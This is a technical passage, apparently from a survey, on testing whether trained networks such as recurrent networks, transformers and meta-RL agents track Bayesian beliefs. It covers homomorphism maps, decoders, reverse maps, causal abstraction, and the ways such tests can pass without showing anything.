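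Earlier work started from decision processes whose states the agent can see, a category that includes the belief MDP. Ravindran and Barto (2004), in *Approximate Homomorphisms*, merge states that behave almost alike and give the merged state their average behaviour. In one of their examples, moving east from one square succeeds with probability 0.9, and moving north from its mirror image succeeds with probability 0.8. With equal weights, the merged square has a success probability of 0.85, which is off by 0.05 for both. If expected rewards are off by at most Kᵣ, transition probabilities are off by at most K in total variation, and the rewards in the smaller process have a range of Δ, then using its best policy in the original process loses at most

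2/(1 − γ) × [Kᵣ + γΔK/(1 − γ)].

The tiger problem shows how loose this can be. Suppose the agent's model says that listening is correct with probability 0.84, when the true figure is 0.85. We can map each lead in the real problem to the same lead in the model. The expected reward for opening a door is then off by at most 1.1, and the probability of the next sound by at most 0.0138. With a reward range of 110 and a discount factor of 0.95, the bound on the loss is

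40 × (1.1 + 19 × 110 × 0.0138) ≈ 1,200.

The actual loss is zero, because in both cases the best policy is to listen until one side leads by two. An agent that listened forever and never opened a door would lose only about 39. The bound would fall to that level only if the model's value for the reliability of listening were within about 0.0003 of the true value.

Most of the excess comes from using the range of rewards to bound the range of values. A reward range of 110 allows the values of two states to differ by up to 2,200, but in this model they differ by at most 9.2. An intermediate step in Ravindran and Barto's proof uses the model's actual values and gives a bound of 44. The remaining excess comes from the error of 1.1 in the reward for opening a door at a lead of one, an action neither policy ever takes.

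Ravindran and Barto note that the true loss can be zero, since the best policy depends only on which action has the highest value. They also note that their definition allows an approximate homomorphism between any two decision processes. Finding an approximate map is therefore informative only if the researcher also reports the size of its errors.

Taylor, Precup and Panangaden (2008), in *Bounding Performance Loss in Approximate MDP Homomorphisms*, call exact homomorphisms brittle because a tiny change in a probability can separate two states that were equivalent. They define a distance between states that matches each action in one state with the most similar action in the other, then compares the matched actions' rewards and the states they lead to, using the same distance for those states. Moving probability between two states that behave alike adds little to this distance. They use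 it to tighten Ravindran and Barto's bound, which they recover by replacing their distance with total variation.

### Does good behaviour require a nearly exact map?

For control, merged states need not have similar transitions. In the altered grid that Majeed and Hutter describe, swapping "up" and "down" in one square changes each action's discounted future value by 0.73γ, and the adjusted rewards cancel this change. The same action now leads with certainty to different places from the square and from its mirror image, so the transitions of any merged state must be at least 1/2 from those of one of them in total variation. Merging the two still hardly affects the agent's reward.

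For prediction, Cifuentes shows that whether an approximate map exists depends on the kind of machine. General stochastic machines can behave identically without any approximate map to a common smallest machine. His example is a process that outputs a start symbol, then a random bit, and then repeats that bit forever. One machine has three states and chooses the bit when it outputs the start symbol. Another has seven states and chooses two bits at that point, and the agent's next action determines which of the two it outputs. The action doesn't change the probabilities, because both bits are fair coin tosses.

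If the two bits are 0 and 1, however, the second machine is in a state that will certainly output 0 after one action and 1 after the other. The three-state machine has no state like this, and any map between the two machines has an error of 1. Cifuentes also proves that if both machines map onto some third machine, at least one of the maps has an error of 1/2 or more. Allowing for error therefore doesn't make an arbitrary hidden-state model a suitable target. The result is not a concern when testing an ordinary recurrent network, which, unlike the seven-state machine, can't encode future bits in advance.

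Causal states exclude machines of that kind, but rare histories cause another problem. Compare a fair coin with a coin that is fair unless its first n tosses are all 0, in which case it gives 0 forever. The largest difference in behaviour is 2⁻ⁿ, or about one in a million for n = 20. The fair coin has one causal state, in which 0 has probability 1/2. The other coin has a causal state in which 0 is certain, so any map from its causal states to the fair coin's has an error of at least 1/2, however large n is.

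A network that stores the last 100 symbols of the even process can fail for the same reason. Its predictions can be exact for the first 100 steps because it still holds the whole history, so with γ = 0.9 its discounted difference from the true process is less than 0.0003. But once its window contains only 1s, it has the same problem as the ten-symbol network, and ε is at least 2/3. Low error on ordinary data therefore does not show that the network has a nearly exact map to causal states.

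Minimal linear machines are more stable. Cifuentes proves that if a process has finite rank, the minimal linear machine of any second process close enough to it in behaviour maps onto the first process's minimal linear machine. The error of the map is at most a constant times the difference in behaviour, and the constant depends only on the first process. For the fair coin, the constant is 2, so the linear machine of the coin that may get stuck on 0 maps onto the fair coin's with an error of at most 2 × 2⁻ⁿ. For the even process, we can calculate a constant of 60 from the probabilities that follow the histories 0 and 01, which applies when the difference in behaviour is below about 0.03.

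The linear result avoids the problem with rare histories because each row of the Hankel matrix is multiplied by the probability of its history, so every number in the row for n zeros is at most 2⁻ⁿ. An error there is small in absolute terms even if the predictions after that history are badly wrong. The theorem also concerns minimal linear machines, and a trained network is usually neither minimal nor linear.

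Causal states are also stable if every history counts equally. Cifuentes defines the distance between two processes as the largest difference between their futures after the same history, over all possible histories, however unlikely. If this distance is less than half the smallest difference between the futures of any two causal states, the causal states of one process map onto those of the other with an error no greater than the distance. For the even process, the closest causal states are the two uncertain beliefs, whose futures differ by 1/6, so the distance must be below 1/12 for this result to apply.

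The tiger problem fails this condition if we include all histories. As the lead grows, the beliefs approach certainty and get closer together, so there is no smallest difference between causal states. The condition also rules out many networks trained on the even process. The usual output calculation gives every symbol a positive probability, including a 0 after 01, which the even process never produces. Cifuentes sets the distance between two processes to 1 if they disagree about which histories are possible.

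Both positive results are also limited because they use distances without discounting. A coin that gives 0 with probability 0.501 is almost indistinguishable from a fair coin over ten tosses, but with a long enough record one can tell them apart almost every time, so the distance between them is 1. The same is true of a network whose predictions are slightly wrong at every step. In the example Cifuentes gives for causal states, the two processes are identical after the first symbol. A trained network is unlikely to differ from its target in this way, so a researcher has to measure the defect directly rather than infer it from good predictions.

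## Running the test on a trained network

To run the test, a researcher computes the correct belief after each of many histories and records the network's state after the same histories. The researcher then fits a map from states to beliefs and checks how the mapped belief changes when a new input arrives. Most of the experiments below leave out this last check. They show that a decoder can recover the belief, and some also test for a map from beliefs to network states.

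### The target, the state and the histories

The researcher first chooses and computes the target. With a known hidden Markov model or POMDP, this means applying Bayes' rule at each step of each history. The target can be easy to compute even when there are infinitely many hidden states. Suppose a coin has an unknown bias, and every bias is equally likely at the start. The belief is then a distribution over all biases from 0 to 1, but the numbers of heads and tails so far determine it completely, and each toss just adds one to a count. It also helps to compute a rival target, such as the beliefs under a simpler model, because a good fit to the intended target is stronger evidence if the same procedure fits the rival badly.

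Next, the researcher decides what to record as the network's state. For a recurrent network, the state is every vector the network carries to the next step. The researcher can check a recording by loading it back into the network, supplying the next input and comparing the result with the original run. If the results differ, the recording has missed part of the state.

The researcher can take histories from ordinary sequences, but these seldom include the cases in which a map is most likely to fail. For the even process, the researcher could add every possible history of up to ten symbols, along with histories in which a 0 is followed by a run of 1s much longer than any in the training data. If the claim about the tiger agent covers all histories, the researcher could force the agent to keep listening when it would normally open a door.

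The researcher then fits the map on some histories and tests it on others. Splitting the data by step is not enough, because neighbouring steps of a sequence share most of their history. Splitting it by sequence still leaves overlap. After five tosses of a coin there are only 32 possible histories, so with 500 sequences in each half, nearly every five-toss history in the test half also occurs in the fitting half. Holding out all histories above a certain length, or all those that pass through certain beliefs, is a harder test.

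### What counts as a transformer's state

Choosing the state is harder for a transformer because it has a separate vector for each layer at each position in the sequence, rather than a single vector that it updates. When a new symbol arrives, each layer computes a vector for the new position, using information that the same layer stored at earlier positions.

One layer's activations at the latest position are therefore not a state in the required sense. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on a process that emits two random bits and then a third bit, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. For an observer who knows where each group of three begins and has just seen its first bit, the next bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the first bit was. The last layer only has to produce next-symbol probabilities, so its activations could be identical after a first bit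 of 0 and a first bit of 1. But if the second bit is 0, the third must equal the first. If the activations were identical, an update rule that used only those activations and the second bit would have the same input in both cases, so it could not produce the two different predictions required.

The trained network did lose information in this way. Shai and colleagues could not recover the beliefs well from any single layer, including the last. They succeeded when they joined the activations of all the layers into one vector.

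Even this long vector is not a complete state. Suppose that at each position, a transformer computes the share of 1s so far by averaging over all the earlier symbols. A decoder could read the share at any position. But if a researcher overwrote it there, the next position would still have the right share, because the network recalculates it from the symbols instead of updating the previous value.

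The complete state is the cached context, which is everything each layer has stored at earlier positions for later positions to read. Together with the next symbol, it determines the next output and the enlarged cache. But the cache grows with every symbol and keeps all its earlier entries, and the first layer computes its entries directly from individual symbols. These entries usually identify the symbols, so the cache may retain the whole history. If so, it is a history recorder, a machine whose state differs for every history, and some map from its states to the beliefs exists whatever the network has learned.

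A reasonable compromise is to let the map read only the latest position while the network updates with its full cache. The update condition still makes sense, because a function of the latest position is also a function of the whole cache. The researcher records the mapped belief, supplies a symbol, lets the network compute the next position, and maps again. To pass, the network must have worked out the belief by the time it reaches each position, rather than only stored the symbols in its cache.

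Context length also matters. Shai and colleagues' transformers had a context window of ten symbols. If such a network reads a longer sequence by dropping the oldest symbol each time, it will fail on the even process in the same way the ten-symbol network does.

### Fitting and scoring the map

The researcher chooses a family of maps and fits one to minimise the belief error, the distance between the mapped belief and the correct one. An affine map is easy to interpret but can miss a belief that the trained network encodes nonlinearly. A small feedforward network can decode more kinds of encoding, but it may also do some of the belief calculation itself.

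A map fitted only to minimise the one-step defect can ignore the network's state entirely. In the tiger problem, for example, the map could send every network state to the belief that the tiger is certainly on the left. Under Bayes' rule, no sound can change a belief that is already certain, so the defect is zero until a door opens. The condition on the starting state excludes this map, because the correct starting belief is 0.5.

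On the test histories, the researcher should report three errors separately, with the worst cases as well as the averages:

- The belief error can be large when every update is right. The tiger agent that starts with a belief of 0.6 has no one-step defect at all, but its belief is wrong until a door opens.
- The one-step defect locates faulty updates. A program that ignores the effect of opening a door has no defect when it listens, and a defect of 0.47 when it opens a door at a lead of two.
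- The output error is the difference between the network's output and the output that fits the mapped belief.

For some targets, the belief error and the one-step defect are closely related. If the target is a pair of counts, a correct update adds one to a count and leaves any existing error unchanged. The one-step defect is then the difference between the errors before and after the step, so it can't exceed the sum of their sizes. A small average belief error therefore limits the average defect along the same histories. It does not limit the defect on untested inputs, and a small average can still include a single large defect.

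### The reverse map

A reverse map sends each belief to a network state. If an exact reverse map exists, any two histories that lead to the same belief also leave the network in the same state, so the network retains nothing about the past except the belief. Fitting a reverse map therefore tests whether the network stores more about the past than the belief. A network that stores more can still represent beliefs, since a homomorphism may send many network states to one belief.

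A reverse map from beliefs to states fails for the earlier network that stores the bits u and w. Its states (0, 0) and (1, 1) both map to A, and the other two map to B, but a reverse map has to assign a single state to each belief. If the researcher fits it by minimising squared error, it assigns the average of each belief's states, which is (1/2, 1/2) for both A and B. Loading this average into the network produces the same output for both beliefs, although A and B require different predictions.

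Mapping A to (0, 0) and B to (0, 1) would make the outputs match, but not the updates. If the belief is A and the next symbol is 0, the belief stays at A, but the network moves from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The surplus memory is u, which records whether the network has read an odd or even number of symbols.

The reverse error is measured in the units of the network's activations, so a layer can score well just because its activations are small. Dividing the error by the variance of the activations avoids this.

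The last step is to repeat the whole procedure on an untrained network with the same design but random weights. If the untrained network gets the same score on some measure, the researcher can't credit that score to training. The test is also worth repeating on several trained networks, because networks that start from different random weights can store the same information differently.

### Meta-learners and Bayes-optimal agents

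In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues fitted maps in both directions. They trained LSTMs as meta-learners, which must adapt to a new task in each episode using only their memory, with their weights fixed. In ten prediction tasks, the network observed draws from a distribution with unknown parameters, such as tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. In four bandit tasks, it repeatedly chose between two levers with unknown payoffs. Each episode lasted 20 steps.

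The researchers recorded both LSTM vectors, which gave 64 numbers for the prediction tasks and 512 for the bandits. They kept only the two to four directions in which the states varied most, as many as the quantities a Bayes-optimal agent tracks in each task, and rescaled the resulting numbers. For the map, they fitted a small feedforward network on 500 episodes and tested it on another 500. They did this for ten trained networks per task.

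In the bandit tasks, the trained network chose the actions, and the researchers gave the same actions and rewards to the Bayes-optimal agent, so the test was on-policy. They compared outputs by the difference between predicted distributions in the prediction tasks, and by the difference in reward in the bandit tasks, because several policies can be equally good there.

The map from network states to Bayes-optimal states worked well, with low state error in almost every task. The Bayes-optimal agent's outputs from the mapped states were also close to the network's own. The reverse map worked less well, and the network's outputs from mapped Bayes-optimal states were often noticeably different from the Bayes-optimal agent's.

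Mikulik and colleagues suspect that an LSTM carries surplus memory. The sequences heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads may leave it in different states, even though they give the same counts and hence the same belief about the coin. Nothing in training rewards the network for merging those states. After 20 tosses there are more than a million possible sequences but only 21 possible pairs of counts, so the LSTM could have many more states than it needs to represent the belief.

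The way the researchers loaded states into the network may also have contributed. The reverse map set only the two to four chosen directions, and the researchers gave every other direction its average value. In the trained networks, the chosen directions accounted for 88 to 97 per cent of the variance, so every loaded state lacked some normal variation that the network's output may depend on. The experiment can't separate this effect from the effect of surplus memory in the chosen directions.

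In the bandit tasks, untrained networks had a low state error, and training often did not change it significantly. Mikulik and colleagues attribute this to a "reservoir effect", in which a large recurrent network with random weights tends to enter a different state after each history. A flexible map can recover the counts from those states, so a low state error does not by itself show what training has added.

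Mikulik and colleagues define simulation in terms of transitions, but their state error is the distance between mapped and correct states along each episode. This is a belief error, so they tested decoding and outputs in both directions but didn't measure the one-step defect separately. For the coin tasks, where the target consists of counts, their low state error still limits the average defect over 20 steps. They scored the maps on episodes of the same length as the training episodes, so the scores don't show whether the maps still work on longer histories.

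### Agents that also learn to predict

*Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) reused this test to compare two kinds of agent. One learned only from reward. In the other, a recurrent network learned to predict the next observation and reward, and a separate policy learned from reward to choose actions. In both agents, a recurrent layer of 256 units fed the policy through a bottleneck of 4 to 16 numbers.

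The tasks included bandits with fixed and changing payoffs, the tiger problem, a version in which the tiger moves at random, and a cart that has to find a hidden goal. Kuo and colleagues used histories from the Bayes-optimal agent, so they also tested the networks on actions that the networks themselves might not have chosen. These are the average state errors of the reverse map for five of the tasks:

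| Task | Bottleneck, reward only | Bottleneck, predictive | Recurrent layer, reward only | Recurrent layer, predictive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-armed bandit | 0.054 | 0.008 | 0.114 | 0.214 |
| Tiger, sounds 80% reliable | 0.080 | 0.029 | 0.250 | 0.283 |
| Moving tiger, sounds 70% reliable | 0.071 | 0.023 | 0.354 | 0.207 |
| Oracle bandit | 0.513 | 0.023 | 0.537 | 0.393 |
| Cart with hidden goal | 0.305 | 0.132 | 0.360 | 0.328 |

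Kuo and colleagues conclude that learning to predict produces representations much closer to Bayes-optimal beliefs. The bottleneck columns support this, but the network's state is the recurrent layer, which alone carries information to the next step. The bottleneck is calculated from that layer. For the recurrent layer, the reverse map did badly for both agents, and the predictive agent had the higher error in two of the five tasks. The forward map from the recurrent layer had an average error of at most 0.012 in every task for both agents. As in the 2020 experiment, the recurrent layer seems to hold the belief along with much other information. Learning to predict mainly changed how much of this information reached the policy.

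The oracle bandit shows why that can matter. One of ten levers pays 5 and the other nine pay 1. An eleventh lever pays at most 1, but the size of its payout identifies the best lever. The agent has six pulls, so it should pull the eleventh lever first and then pull the best lever five times. The predictive agent learned this policy. The reward-only agent learned to pull the eleventh lever first but did not consistently pull the best lever afterward.

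In the reward-only agent, a map could still recover the belief from the recurrent layer with an average error of 0.005. From the bottleneck, the error was 0.065, although it varied widely between training runs. For comparison, always giving each lever a probability of 1/10 would produce an error of 0.09, averaged over the ten probabilities, once the best lever is known. The recurrent layer therefore contained the belief, but much of that information didn't reach the bottleneck, which provides the policy's input.

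Kuo and colleagues argue that this test is more thorough than decoding, which only measures correlations. The output comparisons and the reverse map do add to what decoding measures. But their state errors again compare mapped states with correct ones along a history, so they don't test updates separately. Their output error is a difference in expected reward, which doesn't show whether an action depends on anything besides the belief.

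### Belief geometry in transformers

The experiments on transformers mostly use affine maps. For their process with three hidden states and three symbols, Shai and colleagues used every sequence that fits in the ten-symbol window, a total of 88,572 histories. The mean squared error was about 0.0004, or a typical error of roughly 0.02. The error was similar when they fitted the map on a random fifth of the data and tested it on the rest. The error also fell during training as the network's predictions improved.

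The process with two random bits gives stronger evidence that the network represents more than next-symbol probabilities, because many of the process's 36 belief states share the same probabilities. Shai and colleagues measured the distances between the network's representations of pairs of belief states. Distances between the correct belief states explained 95 per cent of the variation in those measured distances, compared with 31 per cent for distances between the correct next-symbol probabilities.

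All of these results come from decoding beliefs from the network's states. If the fitted map had been exact, the decoded beliefs would have been guaranteed to update correctly within the window, because the histories covered all of it, but the map was only approximate. Shai and colleagues write that they did not directly test whether the network performs Bayesian updates. They also mention a hand-built transformer that perfectly predicts the process with two random bits without storing the beliefs linearly, so a failed linear fit would not have shown that a network lacks the beliefs.

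Riechers and colleagues extended this work to plain recurrent networks and gated recurrent units (GRUs), as well as transformers and LSTMs. Besides the Bloch walk, they used the Moon process, which a three-dimensional linear machine can generate but no finite hidden Markov model or finite quantum system can. They also included a rival target, the beliefs under a model that uses only the last three symbols.

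The targets were compared using the angles between pairs of beliefs, measured before and after fitting. With the smallest linear machine as the target, the fitted angles accounted for at least 99 per cent of the variation in the correct ones. With the rival target, they accounted for between 36 and 56 per cent for the Bloch walk and the Moon process. The linear machine therefore does not fit well merely because an affine map from so many activations can fit anything.

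Riechers and colleagues write that the activations move as if the network were performing Bayesian updates, but they too measured decoding rather than the updates themselves. Testing the updates would take little extra work for the plain recurrent networks and GRUs, because the activations of all the layers together include everything the network carries forward. A researcher could keep the fitted affine map, feed the network each possible next symbol, and compare the mapped vector after that symbol with the correct Bayesian update of the mapped vector before it.

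### Beliefs about two interacting agents

In *Beliefs in Feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to predict the joint record of two simulated agents that respond to each other's actions. They prove that if an observer's beliefs about the two agents start out independent, they stay independent, and the observer can update each one separately. Storing separate beliefs takes far fewer numbers than storing a joint belief. For example, if each agent has three hidden states, and one also has a pending action with three possible values, a joint belief takes 26 numbers and two separate beliefs take 10 in total.

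The joint belief and the pair of separate beliefs contain the same information, so for the homomorphism they are the same target in different coordinates. The choice of coordinates matters for a linear decoder, however. If p is the probability of a state of the first agent and q the probability of a state of the second, the joint belief contains the product pq, which is not a linear function of p and q. A network that stores only the separate beliefs could therefore fail a linear test for the joint belief.

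Ehrlich and colleagues found the separate beliefs after the transformer's last layer. By the end of training, a linear decoder explained at least 99.2 per cent of the variation in each. They then replaced the part of the network's activations that encodes one agent's belief with the encoding from a different sequence. This moved the next-symbol predictions about 98 per cent of the way from the original ones to those that fit the new belief. Partial replacements led to intermediate predictions. The method did not work well for some other processes.

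The intervention tests the output condition more directly than decoding does, because it shows that the predictions depend on the encoded belief. But a correct prediction of the next symbol does not show that the network would update the new belief correctly. To test that, a researcher would replace the belief, supply several more symbols and check whether the later predictions match those obtained by updating the new belief with Bayes' rule. The replacement would have to happen before the last layer, because later positions don't receive the last layer's output.

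### Tests that need no fitted map

A researcher can also test a network without fitting a map, by comparing its outputs after different histories. If two histories have the same causal state, the outputs should match after both, and should still match when the same continuation is added to each. If the histories have different causal states, the outputs should differ after at least one continuation. Vafa and colleagues tested both predictions in 2024. Their comparison of taxi routes, described earlier, tested the first. To test the second, they took histories that end in different states and checked whether the network allows the continuations that are valid after one history but not the other.

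Both parts are necessary because a network can pass one and fail the other. It passes only the first if it gives the same output after every history, and only the second if it gives a different output after every history.

If a network passes both parts exactly, for all pairs and all continuations, a homomorphism to the causal states must exist. If two histories leave the network in the same state, its outputs will be the same after every continuation, so by the second part the histories have the same causal state. We can therefore map each network state to the causal state of any history that produces it. This map respects updates, because histories with the same causal state still share one after the same symbol arrives. The first part guarantees that the output depends only on the causal state. But the test can't detect surplus memory that never affects the outputs, so it doesn't replace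 the reverse map.

In practice, outputs never match exactly. Comparing the probabilities themselves avoids the problem with cutoffs in the taxi experiment. In the even process, each causal state gives a different probability that a 0 comes next, and the closest two, 1/4 and 1/3, differ by 1/12. If the network's output is always within 1/24 of the correct value, the output alone identifies the causal state, so a map from the network's states to the causal states exists. A researcher would still have to check the outputs after rare histories, such as long runs of 1s, where the error is most likely to exceed 1/24.

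Continuations may also need to be longer than the r − 1 symbols that are enough to distinguish the correct futures of r causal states, because a network may make errors that appear only later, as on the taxi rides to distant goals.

The same approach works with the network's states instead of its outputs. Suppose two histories leave the network in states that are 0.001 apart, but their correct beliefs differ by 0.5. Any map that gives the right belief for both must change by 0.5 over that distance, which is a slope of at least 500. A researcher can search the recorded states for such pairs before choosing which kind of map to fit, and so find where every smooth map must have a large belief error.

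## Ruling out passes that show nothing

A network can meet the update condition without having learned anything about the process it reads. For example, a suitable map always exists if the network stores its whole input history. Passing the test also adds nothing if the network's predictions already guarantee it, if the map does the belief calculation itself, or if the researcher chose the target to fit the network. Researchers can restrict the test to exclude these cases, but most restrictions also exclude some networks that do track beliefs.

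### A machine that keeps everything

Consider a machine whose state is a single number, m. It starts at 1/2, and when it reads a symbol x, which is 0 or 1, it moves to

m′ = (m + 2x) / 3.

Nobody has trained this machine, and its rule doesn't depend on the process that produces the symbols. It is a history recorder, because no two histories leave it in the same state. Since m always lies between 0 and 1, reading a 0 gives a state below 1/3 and reading a 1 gives a state above 2/3. We can therefore tell the last symbol x from the current state m′, and then compute the previous state as 3m′ − 2x. Repeating this step recovers the history one symbol at a time. We stop when we reach the starting state, 1/2, which no symbol can lead to because it lies between 1/3 and 2/3.

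Since each state belongs to one history, a map φ can send it to the correct belief for that history. These are the first values of φ for the even process:

| History | State m | Belief φ(m) in (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| nothing seen yet | 1/2 | (2/3, 1/3) |
| 0 | 1/6 | (1, 0) |
| 1 | 5/6 | (1/2, 1/2) |
| 00 | 1/18 | (1, 0) |
| 01 | 13/18 | (0, 1) |
| 10 | 5/18 | (1, 0) |
| 11 | 17/18 | (2/3, 1/3) |

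This map meets the starting condition, and it is exact after every possible history, so it also meets the update condition. The same machine passes for every other process with two symbols. For the process that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit, the second column would stay the same and only the third would change.

The output condition is harder to meet by accident. The machine has no output yet, and an arbitrary one would probably not depend on the belief alone. But a researcher could add an output that recovers the history from m, calculates the belief and gives the probability of the next symbol. The machine would then meet all three conditions and predict perfectly, even though the added output would do the whole calculation.

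In practice, the history soon becomes hard to read. Each 1 divides the distance between m and 1 by three, so after k 1s the map has to distinguish odd runs from even ones at a scale of about 3⁻ᵏ. These are the distances for a history that begins with a 0 and continues with 1s:

| Number of 1s after the 0 | Distance of m from 1 | Hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0103 | A |
| 5 | 0.0034 | B |
| 6 | 0.0011 | A |
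| 7 | 0.0004 | B |
| 8 | 0.0001 | A |

If noise can shift m by 0.001, it can hide the difference between six 1s and seven. The same noise would not matter in a machine that stores p, the probability that the next symbol is 1, because p alternates between 1/2 and 1 throughout the run.

As with the ten-symbol network, an average score could hide this problem. A decoder that guessed A whenever the last six symbols were all 1s, and was right at all other steps, would still score about 96 per cent.

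### Perfect predictors always pass

As we saw when comparing targets, if a network gives the right next-symbol probabilities after every history, there is a map from its reachable states to the causal states that respects updates and preserves outputs. Such a network therefore always passes the test when the targets are causal states.

The converse also holds. If a network passes, and its output is the next-symbol probability of the causal state it maps to, then its predictions are right after every history, by the same induction as for beliefs. So a researcher learns nothing from an exact pass that perfect predictions would not already have shown.

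Li and colleagues describe a program that predicts the next board in tic-tac-toe perfectly by looking up the sequence of moves in a table. They think it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game, but it would pass the test. Small prediction errors make little difference, since a network whose output for the even process is always within 1/24 of the correct value also has an exact map.

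The argument doesn't apply to agents, because an agent can act optimally without tracking its belief. It also doesn't apply to beliefs that distinguish more than the symbols reveal, such as those in the alternating model of a fair coin. Where it does apply, it guarantees only that some map exists. A perfect predictor may have no linear map from its states to the target, so finding a linear map shows more than the argument guarantees.

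To separate surprising results from those the task leads us to expect, Li and colleagues call a world model "emergent" if no simple function recovers it from the network's output. In the even process, the belief is (2 − 2p, 2p − 1), which is a linear function of the correct output, so it can't be emergent in any perfect predictor. In the process that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit, the same output can accompany different beliefs, so the beliefs can be emergent. Failing this condition doesn't show that a predictor of the even process lacks beliefs, since the four-state belief machine fails it too.

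### When the map does the work

To read a belief from the history recorder, the map has to extract every symbol and apply Bayes' rule to all of them, so it performs the entire calculation that the network was supposed to perform. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that experiments that change the network's state can fail to expose this.

Causal abstraction is a way of checking whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. An invertible function, called an alignment map, transforms the numbers in a hidden layer so that each variable of the algorithm has its own block. The researcher then runs the network on two inputs and copies one variable's block from the second run into the first. If the alignment is right, the network's output should match the algorithm's output after the same swap. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share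 of trials in which the two outputs match.

Sutter and colleagues prove that with no limit on the alignment map, any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network that solves the task, under four further assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as strings of text can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
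- The network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.

Because different inputs are assumed to produce different activations at every layer, each layer's activations identify the input, and the map can compute from them what each variable should be. Since every output can also be produced from every layer, the map can make each swap produce activations that lead to the required answer. Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random weights almost surely keep different inputs distinct if they calculate with exact real numbers, though real hardware rounds.

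In the first experiment, a small network received four lists of four numbers. It had to decide whether the first two lists matched, whether the last two did, and whether those two answers were the same. When linear maps were used to align the network with an algorithm that computes both comparisons, accuracy fell sharply in the third layer. With more powerful nonlinear maps, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer. The most complex maps also scored above 80 per cent on networks with random weights.

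They then tested language models from the Pythia family on sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. Only the two larger models learned to do this, but nonlinear maps aligned the algorithm perfectly with untrained models of every size. The theorem doesn't cover the untrained models, because it assumes that the network solves the task. Since these models couldn't solve it, the ability must have come from the fitted map.

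An algorithm that copies the first list and then computes the answer in one step scored only about 50 per cent, even with nonlinear maps. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the maps' limited capacity. Accuracy was also low when the test sentences used names absent from the fitting data. The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but it does not guarantee that a researcher can find it from a limited sample or that it will work on new inputs.

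The history recorder already shows that unrestricted maps allow empty passes of the homomorphism test. The theorem of Sutter and colleagues shows that the usual remedy, overwriting part of a state and checking the output, doesn't rule out an empty pass either if the researcher fitted an arbitrarily powerful map to choose what to overwrite.

### A target chosen to fit

Even a simple map can mislead if the researcher chooses the target only after seeing the network. In 2021, Virgo and colleagues pointed out that one machine can have several consistent but non-equivalent interpretations, and that its dynamics do not determine which is correct. Every machine also has a trivial interpretation, under a model in which there is nothing to learn.

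One of their machines counts how often it receives each of two inputs. It can be interpreted as estimating a coin's unknown bias, which could be anything from 0 to 1. Another machine stores only the difference between the counts, and it can be interpreted as inferring which of two particular biases the coin has. They suggest that this second interpretation can also be applied to the machine that stores both counts.

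Suppose these two biases are 0.8 and 0.2 in favour of heads, and the machine has counted three heads and one tail. If all biases were equally likely at the start, the probability of heads on the next toss is 2/3. If only these two were possible, and equally likely, the probability that the coin favours heads is 16/17, and the probability of heads on the next toss is about 0.76. The machine's counts update correctly under both interpretations. A researcher could tell them apart if the machine output a prediction of 0.67 or 0.76, but it only counts. Virgo and colleagues leave open whether something outside the machine, such as evidence of what its designer intended, could determine which interpretation is correct.

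Some of the same researchers went further in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025), which revisits Conant and Ashby's 1970 claim that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. In the new theorem, a regulator succeeds if there is a set R of good combined states of the agent and environment that the pair never leaves. An observer can then interpret an agent in state x as believing that the environment is in one of the states that R pairs with x.

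These beliefs are sets of possibilities without probabilities. They update consistently because the pair never leaves R. If the environment was in a state the agent considered possible, its next state must be among those that R pairs with the agent's next state. The proof requires little else, so every successful regulator has such an interpretation.

A thermostat shows how weak it can be. Suppose a room warms by one degree a minute when the heater is on and cools by one when it is off. The thermostat gets a signal only when the room reaches 19 degrees, when it turns the heater on, or 25 degrees, when it turns the heater off. The state "on" can be paired with temperatures from 19 to 24, and "off" with temperatures from 20 to 25. The room then always stays between 19 and 25 degrees, so the theorem applies.

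But the thermostat doesn't track what its signals reveal. Someone who knew that the heater was on and the room was between 19 and 24 degrees could narrow the range every minute that no signal arrived. After five minutes, the temperature would have to be 24. The thermostat stays in the same state throughout, so its belief remains "19 to 24". The theorem allows the agent to forget in this way, as long as its new set of possibilities includes everything the exact update would leave. The update condition requires the two sets to be equal, so the thermostat fails it. The theorem therefore doesn't show that every successful regulator passes the homomorphism test.

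Virgo and colleagues give an even simpler example in the 2025 paper. A doorstop has one state and holds a door open just by being there. The theorem assigns it a belief about the door, but that belief never changes.

### Fixing the target and simplifying the map

A researcher can avoid the problem of multiple interpretations by writing down the target before examining the network. The history recorder still passes, because it passes for every target. Fixing the target in advance can also exclude a good predictor if the target makes distinctions that the symbols never reveal, as the alternating model of a fair coin does. A less restrictive method is to search freely for a target in one trained network, then fix that target before testing networks trained from different random weights.

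Restricting the map to linear functions excludes the one-number recorder for the even process. Once a 0 has appeared, the best straight-line function of m accounts for only one seventh of the variation in the belief. Linear maps also worked better for Sutter and colleagues in the language models. In the largest model, the linear maps' accuracy roughly followed the model's performance during training, while an eight-layer nonlinear map scored almost perfectly from the start.

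In a network with many units, though, even a linear map can overfit. With 512 units, the states after 500 histories can be linearly independent, and if they are, a linear map can fit any beliefs to those histories exactly. Testing the map on new histories exposes this kind of overfitting, but it doesn't rule out every pass that shows nothing. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, show that a linear map can accurately decode almost any smooth target from a rich enough set of random features, even on new data.

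In one simulation, a fixed random function turned two hidden numbers into 256 inputs for a network. With about 100 units, a linear decoder could recover the two numbers almost perfectly from an untrained network, so the decoder's accuracy no longer distinguished that network from a trained one.

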